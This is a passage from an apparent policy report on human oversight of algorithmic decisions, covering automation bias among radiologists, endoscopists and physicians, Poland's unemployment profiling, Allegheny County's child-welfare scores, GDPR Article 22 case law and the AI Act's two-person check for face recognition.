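| Errors that the reader corrects | 59 | 74 | 137 |
| Correct suggestions that the reader spoils | 142 | 131 | 124 |
| Wrong categories after review | 383 | 357 | 287 |

Only the very experienced readers improved on the system's suggestions, and only slightly. They corrected almost half of the wrong suggestions but also changed one in six of the correct ones. If those rates held, their review would add more errors than it removed whenever the system was wrong in fewer than about 28% of cases, and a product with an error rate that high would be hard to sell.

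The formula weighs all errors equally, but missing a cancer matters far more to the patient than some confusions between neighbouring BI-RADS categories. The result therefore does not justify doing without the radiologist.

### What a reading experiment leaves out

Dratsch and colleagues did not have their radiologists read the images without AI. Some of the 12 images with wrong suggestions may have been so difficult that the radiologists would have got them wrong anyway.

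In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied ten readers from the breast screening programme of Britain's National Health Service, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, the same cases with the actual output of a commercial AI product. For the 14 cancers that the product had failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, so they made more errors of omission. Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer fixations per second on these images with AI (0.44) than without it (0.47).

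The result for healthy women is harder to explain as automation bias. In 14 cases the product had marked something harmless, yet the readers correctly cleared 39% of these women with AI, up from 21% without it. The radiology news site AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one such case. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without AI, but only two did when they could see the product's marks, which had scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. The low scores may have reassured them.

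In the second round, the readers missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women, as would happen if they recalled fewer women for further tests. They may have become less suspicious overall. The AI could have caused this, but so could seeing the same cases again, because the round with AI always came second. The fall from 71% to 39% is therefore strong evidence that something went wrong in that round, but somewhat weaker evidence that the missing marks alone were responsible.

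AI support can also direct radiologists' attention to lesions. The Radiological Society of North America's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms* describes an experiment in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. With AI, the radiologists were more accurate and spent more time on the areas that contained lesions.

All these experiments differ greatly from everyday practice. Two thirds of the cases in the British experiment were cancers, while a screening programme finds cancer in about five or six of every 1,000 women. Wrong suggestions made up 30% of the main set in the German and Dutch experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. A product that errs less often would deserve more trust, but its rare errors might also be harder to notice, so it is unclear whether doctors do better or worse in practice than in the laboratory. Mistakes in a reading experiment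 also harm no patient. And these experiments usually test one reader at a time. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that many screening programmes, including Germany's, require two radiologists to read each examination independently, sometimes followed by a conference to settle the result.

### The Swedish screening trial

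The MASAI trial tested a complete workflow on women who had come for ordinary screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination without AI. In the other group, an AI tool first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, examinations scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scored 10 went to two. The tool also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. At least one radiologist read every examination, so the tool never cleared a woman by itself.

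*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, an increase of 29%. They also had 44% less reading to do. The control group needed two readings per examination, so the AI group needed about 1.12, which means that two radiologists read roughly one examination in eight.

A screening programme that finds more cancers may not miss fewer dangerous ones, because the extra cancers might have grown too slowly to cause harm. The researchers therefore followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women.

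The trial does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers, although the university presents the result as 12% fewer. It was designed to test whether the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher than with the usual workflow. The ratio between the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The AI workflow passed because the upper end was below 1.20, but the interval also includes 1, which would mean no difference. The evidence for higher sensitivity is firmer. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. So the hospitals nearly halved the reading without sending more healthy women for further tests.

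The trial's results look much better than the laboratory results, probably because of how it used AI. The risk score determined which images would benefit most from a second radiologist, much as the audio warning in the hiring example flagged applications worth a closer look. A wrong score of 10 added some reading time, while an image wrongly scored 3 was still read by one radiologist instead of two.

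The risk also lies in the low scores. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that the version of the tool used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had detected at screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. Under the Swedish rule, more than half of those interval cancers would have gone to a single radiologist who had a reassuring score. Some may not have been visible yet, but the British experiment suggests that a lone reader would also miss some visible ones. Because MASAI compared two whole workflows, it does not show how many cancers with low scores the single readers caught, or how much of the benefit came from the allocation of readers and how much from the marks on the images.

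*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each examination without knowing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score exceeded a preset limit, the examination went to a consensus conference even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement also outperformed conventional reading. It protects the radiologists' first judgement from automation bias, but two of them must still read every examination, so programmes short of staff are left without the reduction in reading work that makes the MASAI workflow attractive.

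### Do doctors lose skill?

Both workflows depend on radiologists who can read a mammogram unaided, and Bainbridge warned that such skills fade without use. The best-known medical test of her warning comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark possible growths on the live video.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced an AI tool in late 2021 and had it active on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after it. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795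 examinations before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 after it. The fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. In January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the freed capacity for more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. Doctors under more pressure may look less thoroughly, and the study has no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel. The centres with the highest initial rates saw the largest falls, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination as before.

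With AI switched on, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. This was also below the original 28.4%, although the difference was not significant after adjustment. The doctors may have become less careful, with the tool only partly making up for it, but a change in patients or working conditions could also explain the lower rate, so these results do not settle the matter either.

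A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who used AI in colonoscopies and then stopped. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. It measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among inexperienced doctors, this share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. Among experienced doctors, it changed little, from 28.3% to 26.7% and then 27.2%. Neither group's share differed significantly between the first phase and the last.

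Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days when their unaided results fell, while the Norwegian ones had stopped, so the effect may disappear once doctors stop using the tool. The Norwegian data are also limited, because three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and the inexperienced group had by then gained well over a year of practice, which could hide a loss of skill. On present evidence, a temporary drop in attention is more plausible than a lasting loss of skill. A temporary drop still matters for the fallback, because a doctor whose AI tool breaks down is in the same position as the Polish endoscopists on a day without AI.

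### Wrong advice from a language model

An image tool gives a mark or a category, while a language model can produce a fluent argument for its answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unchanged, and the other half received recommendations with errors that the researchers had inserted for three of the cases.

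About 70% of the participants chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*. Three physicians then scored the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received. The group with unchanged advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The group with unchanged advice ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the group with flawed advice.

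If these averages cover all six cases, they understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's advice was sound. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the second group named the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice, far below 90.5%. These doctors still resisted wrong advice more often than the mammogram readers did.

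The course did not fully protect the doctors from automation bias, which counts against relying on a training module to satisfy Article 14(4)(b). How much it helped is unknown because the trial had no untrained group. The trial also had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from good advice helping the first group rather than bad advice harming the second. The researchers supplied the errors, so the age of ChatGPT-4o matters little for the result. A newer model would make fewer mistakes of its own and might give more persuasive explanations for the remaining ones.

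### What the provider can design and what the hospital decides

A provider could design its software to hide the AI's output until the doctor has recorded a first reading. *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, a column by Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, advises trainees to form their own reading before they open the output and calls this "the cheapest available protection" against anchoring on someone else's answer. A software lock would enforce the habit even when the doctor is tired. It would also slow the doctor down and prevent the AI's marks from guiding the first search. None of the experiments described here compared showing the output before and after the first reading, so the case for a lock rests on how automation bias is thought to work. A lock is hardly practical in colonoscopy, where the advice is useful only while the camera is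 passing the growth.

Providers can also choose whether to show confidence scores. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Thomas Dratsch suggests showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reaches its results, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. A score can help a doctor dismiss a weak mark, which may have happened in the British experiment, but it doesn't help with a cancer that the tool has not marked. Scores are also easy to misread. Pesapane warns that an output of 87 does not mean an 87% chance of cancer.

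For unmarked cancers, the more important setting is the threshold above which the tool displays a mark. A lower threshold leaves fewer cancers unmarked but puts more marks on healthy tissue, and each mark takes up readers' time. The British readers needed a median of 25 seconds for a case without marks and 34 seconds for one with four or more. AuntMinnie reports that the researchers want vendors to reduce missed cancers without increasing the number of marks. Changing the threshold cannot do both, so the provider would have to improve the model itself.

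The provider can also decide when the AI comes in. MASAI used it to allocate readers before the radiologists started, and again during the reading. ScreenTrustCAD used it alongside two readers who could not see its result. An editorial on the 2023 experiment, which AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) summarises, recommends running AI in the background as a triage system. The trial results make this the best-supported of the design choices, but a provider can only offer such a workflow, and the hospital or screening programme has to supply the second radiologist.

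Hospitals decide who reads with the tool. In the mammography experiment, readers corrected between a fifth and almost half of the wrong suggestions, depending on who was reading. Hospitals also set the number of images per session and can schedule regular sessions without AI. They also have to notice when the tool changes. In an editorial quoted in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), Paola Clauser, a radiologist in Vienna, advises each institution to test its AI regularly on images representative of its own patients, because updates to the AI or the mammography machine can alter performance without anyone noticing.

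Pesapane suggests a simpler check, in which doctors add one line to a log every time they disagree with the AI. Once the hospital knows which patients had cancer, it can use the log to see how often its doctors were right to overrule the AI. The provider can build the log into the software, but only the hospital can give doctors time to fill it in and assign someone to read it.

Hospitals also decide how to use the time that AI saves. A screening programme with 44% less reading to do could give its radiologists longer for difficult cases, or it could cut posts. If it cuts posts in proportion, it will have little more than half the radiologists it needs when it has to fall back on reading without AI.

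## Officials reviewing algorithmic decisions about people

Public authorities use algorithms to help decide who gets job training, which families a social worker visits and which defendants stay in custody until trial. An official usually makes the final decision. Oversight is harder here than in medical imaging, because many of these systems predict what people will do. A biopsy can show whether a radiologist was right to dismiss a mark, but an official who overrules a risk score may never find out whether that was right. If a defendant is kept in jail, for example, no one can see whether they would have come to court.

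### Green's case against relying on human oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents from around the world that require or recommend such oversight. Twenty-three were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and the other ten concerned risk assessments in American criminal justice and a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions that are "solely" automated. Fourteen stress that officials must have discretion to depart from the algorithm's output. Seven require "meaningful" human involvement, which generally means that the official can disagree with the algorithm, understands how it works and considers all the relevant information.

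Green first finds that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. Restrictions on solely automated decisions change little, because officials already make the final decision in most high-stakes settings, and elsewhere an agency can escape the restriction by adding someone to approve the output without scrutiny. Officials can depart from an algorithm's recommendation, but doing so often makes decisions worse. American judges frequently override recommendations to release defendants, which raises detention rates, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

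The requirements for meaningful involvement do not solve the problem either. In several experiments, explanations made people trust recommendations more, even wrong ones. In simulated cases, judges, law students and laypeople who saw a risk score gave risk more weight relative to other considerations, apparently without noticing.

This evidence is uneven. Some of it comes from laypeople in online experiments. The studies of judges show the direction of the overrides more clearly than whether they were mistaken, since nobody knows how the detained defendants would have behaved if released. The racial disparities are harder to explain away, because they appear between defendants with the same score.

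The second finding is that an oversight requirement can make a flawed system acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court had doubts about the tool's accuracy and fairness, so it required a list of warnings and relied on judges' discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is circular, because a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence can't improve sentencing, so there is no reason to use it.

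An agency can also use the requirement for human review to deflect criticism of an algorithm it promotes as reliable. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, but answered public criticism by calling it only a "second opinion" that staff would review. When such a system does harm, people tend to blame the official who accepted its output instead of the leaders who bought the system.

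### Justification before use

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify an algorithm in writing before using it for high-stakes decisions. The agency must first show that the decision should involve an algorithm. Some uses would be banned outright, however accurate the system or its overseers. For other uses, the algorithm's role depends on how trustworthy it is and how much individual judgement the decision requires. A trustworthy algorithm could make most decisions that need little judgement, while an untrustworthy one should have no part in decisions that need a lot. In other cases, officials should decide alone unless experiments show that the algorithm improves their decisions.

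If the agency wants officials to oversee the algorithm, it would also have to provide evidence that they can. Developers would first test this with laypeople in a laboratory, then test it with the officials who will use the system, and keep tracking overrides once the system is in use. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the City Council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

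The proposal would fill a gap in the EU's rules, since Article 14 of the AI Act requires a design that people can oversee but doesn't specify how a provider must prove this. It would be expensive, especially for a small town. Laboratory results also may not predict what officials do when a real child or defendant is involved. But a test before use could at least identify designs that help. Green cites experiments in which people worked better with an algorithm if they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. These findings support the software lock suggested earlier for radiologists.

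### Poland's profiling of unemployed people

In 2014, Poland's labour ministry gave local job centres a program that sorted unemployed people into three "profiles". According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the program scored each person on 24 items. Eight of these, such as age, sex and length of unemployment, came from existing records. A counsellor supplied the other 16 in an interview, by matching the person's answers to lists of options that the person could not see. The profile determined which kinds of help someone could apply for. The program placed about a third of the unemployed in the third profile, for people with the least "employment potential", and job centres had almost nothing to offer most of them.

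Counsellors could change the program's suggested profile, but they did so in only 0.58% of cases. They knew the option existed, since 49.3% of them had used it at least once. At that rate, if the program had misjudged, say, 5% of people, the counsellors would have corrected at most about 12% of its errors, even if every change was right.

The software discouraged counsellors from overriding the profile. They had to type a justification if they changed it, but had nothing more to do if they accepted it. The program recorded every change and displayed a reminder that it did so, and the ministry could inspect the changes. Working conditions also discouraged overrides. In 2014, each counsellor was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people. The average interview took 5.2 minutes that December, and 69% of interviews in 2015 took four minutes or less.

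AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article by the researcher Jędrzej Niklas, adds that staff feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. The EDPS describes a similar fear among overseers in general, who worry that a recommendation they reject will turn out to be correct.

According to *Time to Question if We Should*, by Delobelle, Scott and colleagues, staff accepted the automatic profile in 99.4% of cases, even when they knew it was wrong. Automation bias, or trusting the machine too much, cannot fully explain why they rejected so few profiles, because they sometimes recognised an error and let it stand. A warning about automation bias would not have helped in those cases, but more time or an easier way to correct the profile might have.

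The override rate also understates how much counsellors influenced the results. They decided how to phrase questions, whether to ask them at all and which option came closest to an answer. The list of 22 obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness or a criminal record. For a homeless person, some counsellors ticked "too much competition" or "health restrictions". Others made sure the person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) likewise found that staff worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it.

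These workarounds gave counsellors some power over the outcome but were poor safeguards. They did not appear in the override statistics, and unemployed people could neither see which options the counsellor had ticked nor appeal against the profile. The workarounds could also hurt people, since those given the third profile lost access to most programmes.

The ministry wanted staff to have the final say, but it also wanted job centres across the country to decide in the same way, and every override made decisions less uniform. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, note that the job centres belonged to local government, not the ministry, which could influence them only indirectly, through legislation or software. That may be why the software discouraged overrides.

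Other institutions eventually stopped the system. The state audit office found it ineffective, and potentially discriminatory because single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to be assigned to the third profile. The Panoptykon Foundation, a campaign group, went to court to obtain the scoring rules. In 2018, the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament should have specified in law what data the tool could use, and the government abolished profiling in 2019. This supports Green's emphasis on institutions, although these ones acted only after job centres had used the system for years.

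### Overseers with biases of their own

Officials who feel free to disagree with a system may still disagree for the wrong reasons. The Joint Research Centre's experiment on hiring and lending tested this. According to the European Commission, the 1,411 participants worked in Italy and Germany and received recommendations from either a generic AI system that discriminated or one programmed to be fair. The researchers then interviewed some of the participants and held workshops with them, with policymakers and with experts on fair AI.

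In a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, participants followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the system was biased. Their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic system. Participants' choices showed less gender bias with the fair system, but their own prejudices still affected the results.

The earlier formula shows that an overseer who rejects wrong and correct recommendations at the same rate (d = f) reduces errors only if the system is wrong more than half the time. Providers would struggle to sell such a system, so indiscriminate disagreement is of little use.

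The Joint Research Centre's EU Policy Lab has described the result in two ways. It first wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice" (EU Policy Lab, 2024), then stressed that they were just as likely to follow a biased system as a fair one (EU Policy Lab, 2025). Both descriptions can be true. If each decision was a choice between two people, an overseer who ignored the advice would still agree with it about half the time, so 55% agreement would indicate only a weak influence. In that case, the main problem was the overseers' own preferences rather than automation bias.

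Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested a related idea, which they call selective adherence. An official might follow an algorithm's advice when it fits a stereotype about a group and disregard it when it does not. The bias would then be hard to see, because an apparently neutral score would support each biased decision.

In three experiments in the Netherlands, participants made decisions about school teachers with the help of a performance prediction. In the second, with 904 people, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group. This effect did not differ significantly between advice from an algorithm and advice from a human expert. The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and did not find that they favoured advice that matched the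 stereotype.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest timing explains the difference. They surveyed the civil servants shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly on the basis of a discriminatory risk-scoring algorithm. Officials may therefore have been unusually alert to discrimination. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment could not test it, so the direct evidence for selective adherence comes from ordinary citizens, not officials.

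Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias in any of their three experiments, which tested whether people follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert who gives the same advice. The medical experiments with radiologists tested whether people follow wrong advice, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Someone who defers equally to bad advice from both sources would show no bias in the Dutch experiments and a strong bias in the medical ones.

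### Call screeners who noticed wrong scores

The best evidence that officials can catch a system's errors comes from a software fault in Allegheny County. Call workers at the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect a social worker should investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that predicts whether a child will be placed outside the home and whether someone will report concerns about the child again, and displays a risk score from 1 to 20. If the placement score was 18 or higher, the tool marked the report as a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

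The county later discovered that the tool had miscalculated some of its inputs, mainly because database queries had wrongly returned zeros. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. Their data cover 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but enough were wrong to show whether workers followed them blindly.

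The workers paid attention to the tool. The share of reports they sent for investigation stayed at about 45%, but it rose from 58% to 71% among reports that the correct calculation would have marked for mandatory investigation. But when the tool displayed too low a score, they often sent the report for investigation anyway. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation if the correct score was higher, and around 30% otherwise.

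The outcomes of these investigations suggest that the workers were right. Among the investigated reports in this range, social workers opened a case in more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

Workers were less good at spotting scores that were too high. They closed 43% of the reports that the tool had wrongly marked as mandatory, compared with 34% of all reports marked as mandatory, so they must have closed a somewhat smaller share of the correctly marked ones. Below the highest scores, they treated reports with inflated scores much like those with correct ones. The need for supervisor approval cannot explain this, because it did not apply to these lower-scored reports. Some inflated scores may have been too close to the correct ones to notice, or workers may have preferred an unnecessary visit to the risk of leaving a child in danger.

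Workers had information that the faulty score did not reflect. They knew what the caller had said, which the tool did not use, and they could open the county's records on the family, which still showed the correct history even when the tool had read it as zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that these workers had learned to make decisions from calls and records before the tool existed, and wonder whether people hired later would do as well. Bainbridge raised the same question about operators who have never run the plant by hand.

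The tool displayed only a number, without reasons or inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that if it had shown more, workers might have discovered the fault by looking at the inputs, or they might have trusted the summary and stopped consulting the original records. A provider who wants to help people interpret a score should therefore be careful not to replace the independent source they could check it against.

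The study is limited in an important way because it judges the displayed scores mainly against what the same model would have calculated from correct data. The workers noticed a broken calculation, which is easier than noticing a flaw in the model itself. If the records exaggerated the risk in poor families because these families have more contact with public services, a correctly calculated score would exaggerate it too. However, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that, among reports that should have been mandatory, investigation rates were unrelated to poverty in the family's neighbourhood. They also found no sign that workers increased racial disparities by following the tool, unlike in the studies of American judges.

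Both the Polish and the American software made it more trouble to override some results than to accept them, yet the Allegheny workers closed about a third of the reports marked as mandatory, while Polish counsellors changed fewer than one profile in 100. The counsellors met people in person and sometimes knew that the profile was wrong, so lack of information does not explain the gap. The Allegheny workers had time to consult other sources, and the county expected them to treat the score as one factor among several. The two jobs differ in many other ways, but the comparison suggests that a small obstacle to overriding matters most when staff are short of time and afraid of being questioned.

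### The legal test for human involvement

In the EU, how much an official contributes to a decision can determine whether it is lawful. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. These still require safeguards, which for contracts and consent include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision. A separate directive sets similar limits for the police and criminal courts.

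An organisation does not necessarily escape Article 22 by having an employee approve every output. Official guidelines on the article, which *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes, say that an organisation cannot avoid it "by fabricating human involvement" and that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". As Green summarises the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant information.

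The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed a related way around the rule in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and passes the scores to banks. A woman who had been refused a loan asked the agency how it had arrived at her score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and the bank made the decision.

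The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with low scores. The judges also saw a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The agency would then have had no duty to explain that decision, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

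After this judgment, a signature at the end of the process gives little protection. A loan officer may have authority to approve an applicant with a low score, but if officers almost never do so, the decision is in effect automated. The Polish system ended before the judgment, but it would have been hard to defend as merely advisory, because interviews lasted four minutes and staff accepted profiles they knew were wrong. A law can authorise automated decisions if it contains suitable safeguards, but AlgorithmWatch notes that Poland's law did not let unemployed people challenge the result or demand human intervention.

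The judgment also makes the organisation that produces a score directly responsible, but this does not extend to every provider. SCHUFA calculated the scores itself from data it held. A company that sells scoring software for an employer to run on its own applicants usually does not decide how the employer uses their data, so the duties under Article 22 would normally fall on the employer. In that case, the provider's duty to design for oversight comes from the AI Act.

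The court did not say how strongly a bank must rely on a score before the rule applies. According to the consultation document, nobody has yet fully defined what makes human intervention meaningful. Levitina (2024) argues in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that neither law adequately addresses the quality of oversight.

How often officials disagree with a system can be a misleading measure of how well they review its decisions. Green reports that some official guidance treats near-constant agreement as a sign of a solely automated decision. But if a system is wrong in 2% of cases, a perfect reviewer agrees with it 98% of the time, and so might one who hardly looks. An official who reversed 10% of its yes-or-no decisions at random would seem more independent, but in 10,000 cases would correct about 20 errors and overturn about 980 correct decisions.

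Green objects to treating frequent overrides as a sign of quality and argues that an agency should improve or abandon an algorithm that officials often need to override. A better measure is whether officials override more often when the system is wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues could check this in Allegheny County only because a fault had produced wrong scores and the county had disclosed it.

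## Face recognition and the two-person check

Data protection law leaves open how much a person must contribute to a decision. For face recognition, Article 14(5) of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online text, bars a deployer from acting on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The provider must choose oversight measures that ensure this.

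The rule covers remote biometric identification, which means working out who someone is, usually at a distance and without their taking part, by comparing their face or another physical feature with a database. If data protection law allows a stadium to compare arriving fans with photos of banned ones, two people would need to confirm each match before a steward stops anyone. The rule does not cover a passport gate that only compares a traveller with the photo in their own passport.

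Police, migration, border and asylum authorities are exempt from the two-person check only where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Exempt authorities must still follow the rest of Articles 14 and 26. The exemption makes some sense for live cameras, because a suspect may walk away before a second officer has looked. It makes less sense for searches of old CCTV images, where a few more minutes seldom matter and a false match can put someone in jail. A national law could exempt live use and keep the check for searches of old images.

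### How a search finds look-alikes

Such a search starts with an image of an unknown person, perhaps a still from a shop's camera. In England and Wales, according to the government guide *Police use of facial recognition*, trained staff compare the image with custody photos in the Police National Database, and the system produces a list. The software turns each face into a set of measurements and ranks the photos by how close their measurements are to those of the unknown face. A system that always returns the eight closest faces will do so even when the person is not in the database. Some systems leave out candidates below a minimum similarity score, which shortens the list but does not guarantee that the right person is on it.

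The software lists a wrong candidate because the face is similar to the suspect's, so the reviewer is comparing the suspect with one of the closest look-alikes among perhaps millions of people. This is much harder than telling two random strangers apart. A larger database tends to contain closer look-alikes. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, found a possible sign of this in searches of Australian passport photos. Participants judged 52.3% of lists correctly for non-white applicants and 48.1% for white ones. About three quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had more white faces to pick close look-alikes from.

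### How well people match unfamiliar faces

People may underestimate how hard it is to match strangers to photos, because they easily recognise friends even in bad ones. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, tested 30 officers at the Sydney passport office. Students came to the officers' desks, and the officers compared each student with a laptop photo of either that student or a look-alike. The officers accepted 14% of the wrong photos and rejected 6% of the right ones. The task was easier than real passport work because the photos were only days old and the researchers picked each look-alike from just 17 people. Officers with longer service did no better. Officers rarely learn whether a decision was right, so they have little chance to improve with practice.

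Candidate lists are even harder. In the 2015 experiment, participants saw an applicant's photo with eight faces from a database of more than a million. Half of the lists included an older photo of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick it out or say it was absent.

| Group | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 48 untrained people | 47.6% |
| 24 passport officers who check such lists as part of their job | 48.1% |
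| 7 specialist facial examiners | 69.1% |

Someone who answered "absent" every time would have scored 50% without ever catching a fraudulent application. The examiners missed the right face about as often as the others did but picked a wrong face less often, which matters more for preventing wrongful arrests. Seven examiners are too few to show whether training or natural ability made the difference. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports that seven "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional natural ability to identify faces, scored 76% on the same test.

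Scores among the passport staff ranged from 20% to 85%, so a test would be a better guide to a reviewer's competence than a training certificate or years of service. These tests used old software and photos taken years apart. Newer software finds the right person more often, but its wrong candidates may also be closer look-alikes.

### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose each of two reviewers accepts 20% of false matches. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* (Carragher and Hancock, 2026) found a similar rate among 113 members of the public, who at first judged 21% of pairs showing different people to be the same person. If the reviewers' errors are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of false matches get past both, or 40 out of 1,000. If they err on exactly the same faces, the second reviewer catches none of the first one's errors, and 200 out of 1,000 get through.

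Most pairs of reviewers will fall somewhere in between. Let p be each reviewer's error rate and r the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. The share of false matches that both accept is

p² + r × p(1 − p)

Requiring two confirmations also increases the chance of missing a true match, because either reviewer can reject it. Carragher and Hancock's participants at first rejected 15% of true matches, so the last column below uses that rate.

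| Correlation between errors | False matches that both accept | True matches that at least one rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 28% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 21% |
| 1 | 20% | 15% |

Real reviewers are not independent. When two people rated the same pairs of photos for how likely each pair was to show one person, their ratings had a correlation of about 0.5. This figure includes pairs that both people judged correctly, so it is not the r in the formula, but it shows that people tend to find the same faces alike. Two ratings by the same person had a correlation of about 0.7, so asking a second person adds more than asking the first one again.

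Tiredness may make reviewers' errors overlap more. When participants did the test three times in one session, they increasingly answered "same", and their accuracy on pairs showing different people fell from 78.7% to 69.5%. Two tired reviewers could therefore become more likely to accept the same false matches. In a face search, they also look at the same blurred image and the same look-alike.

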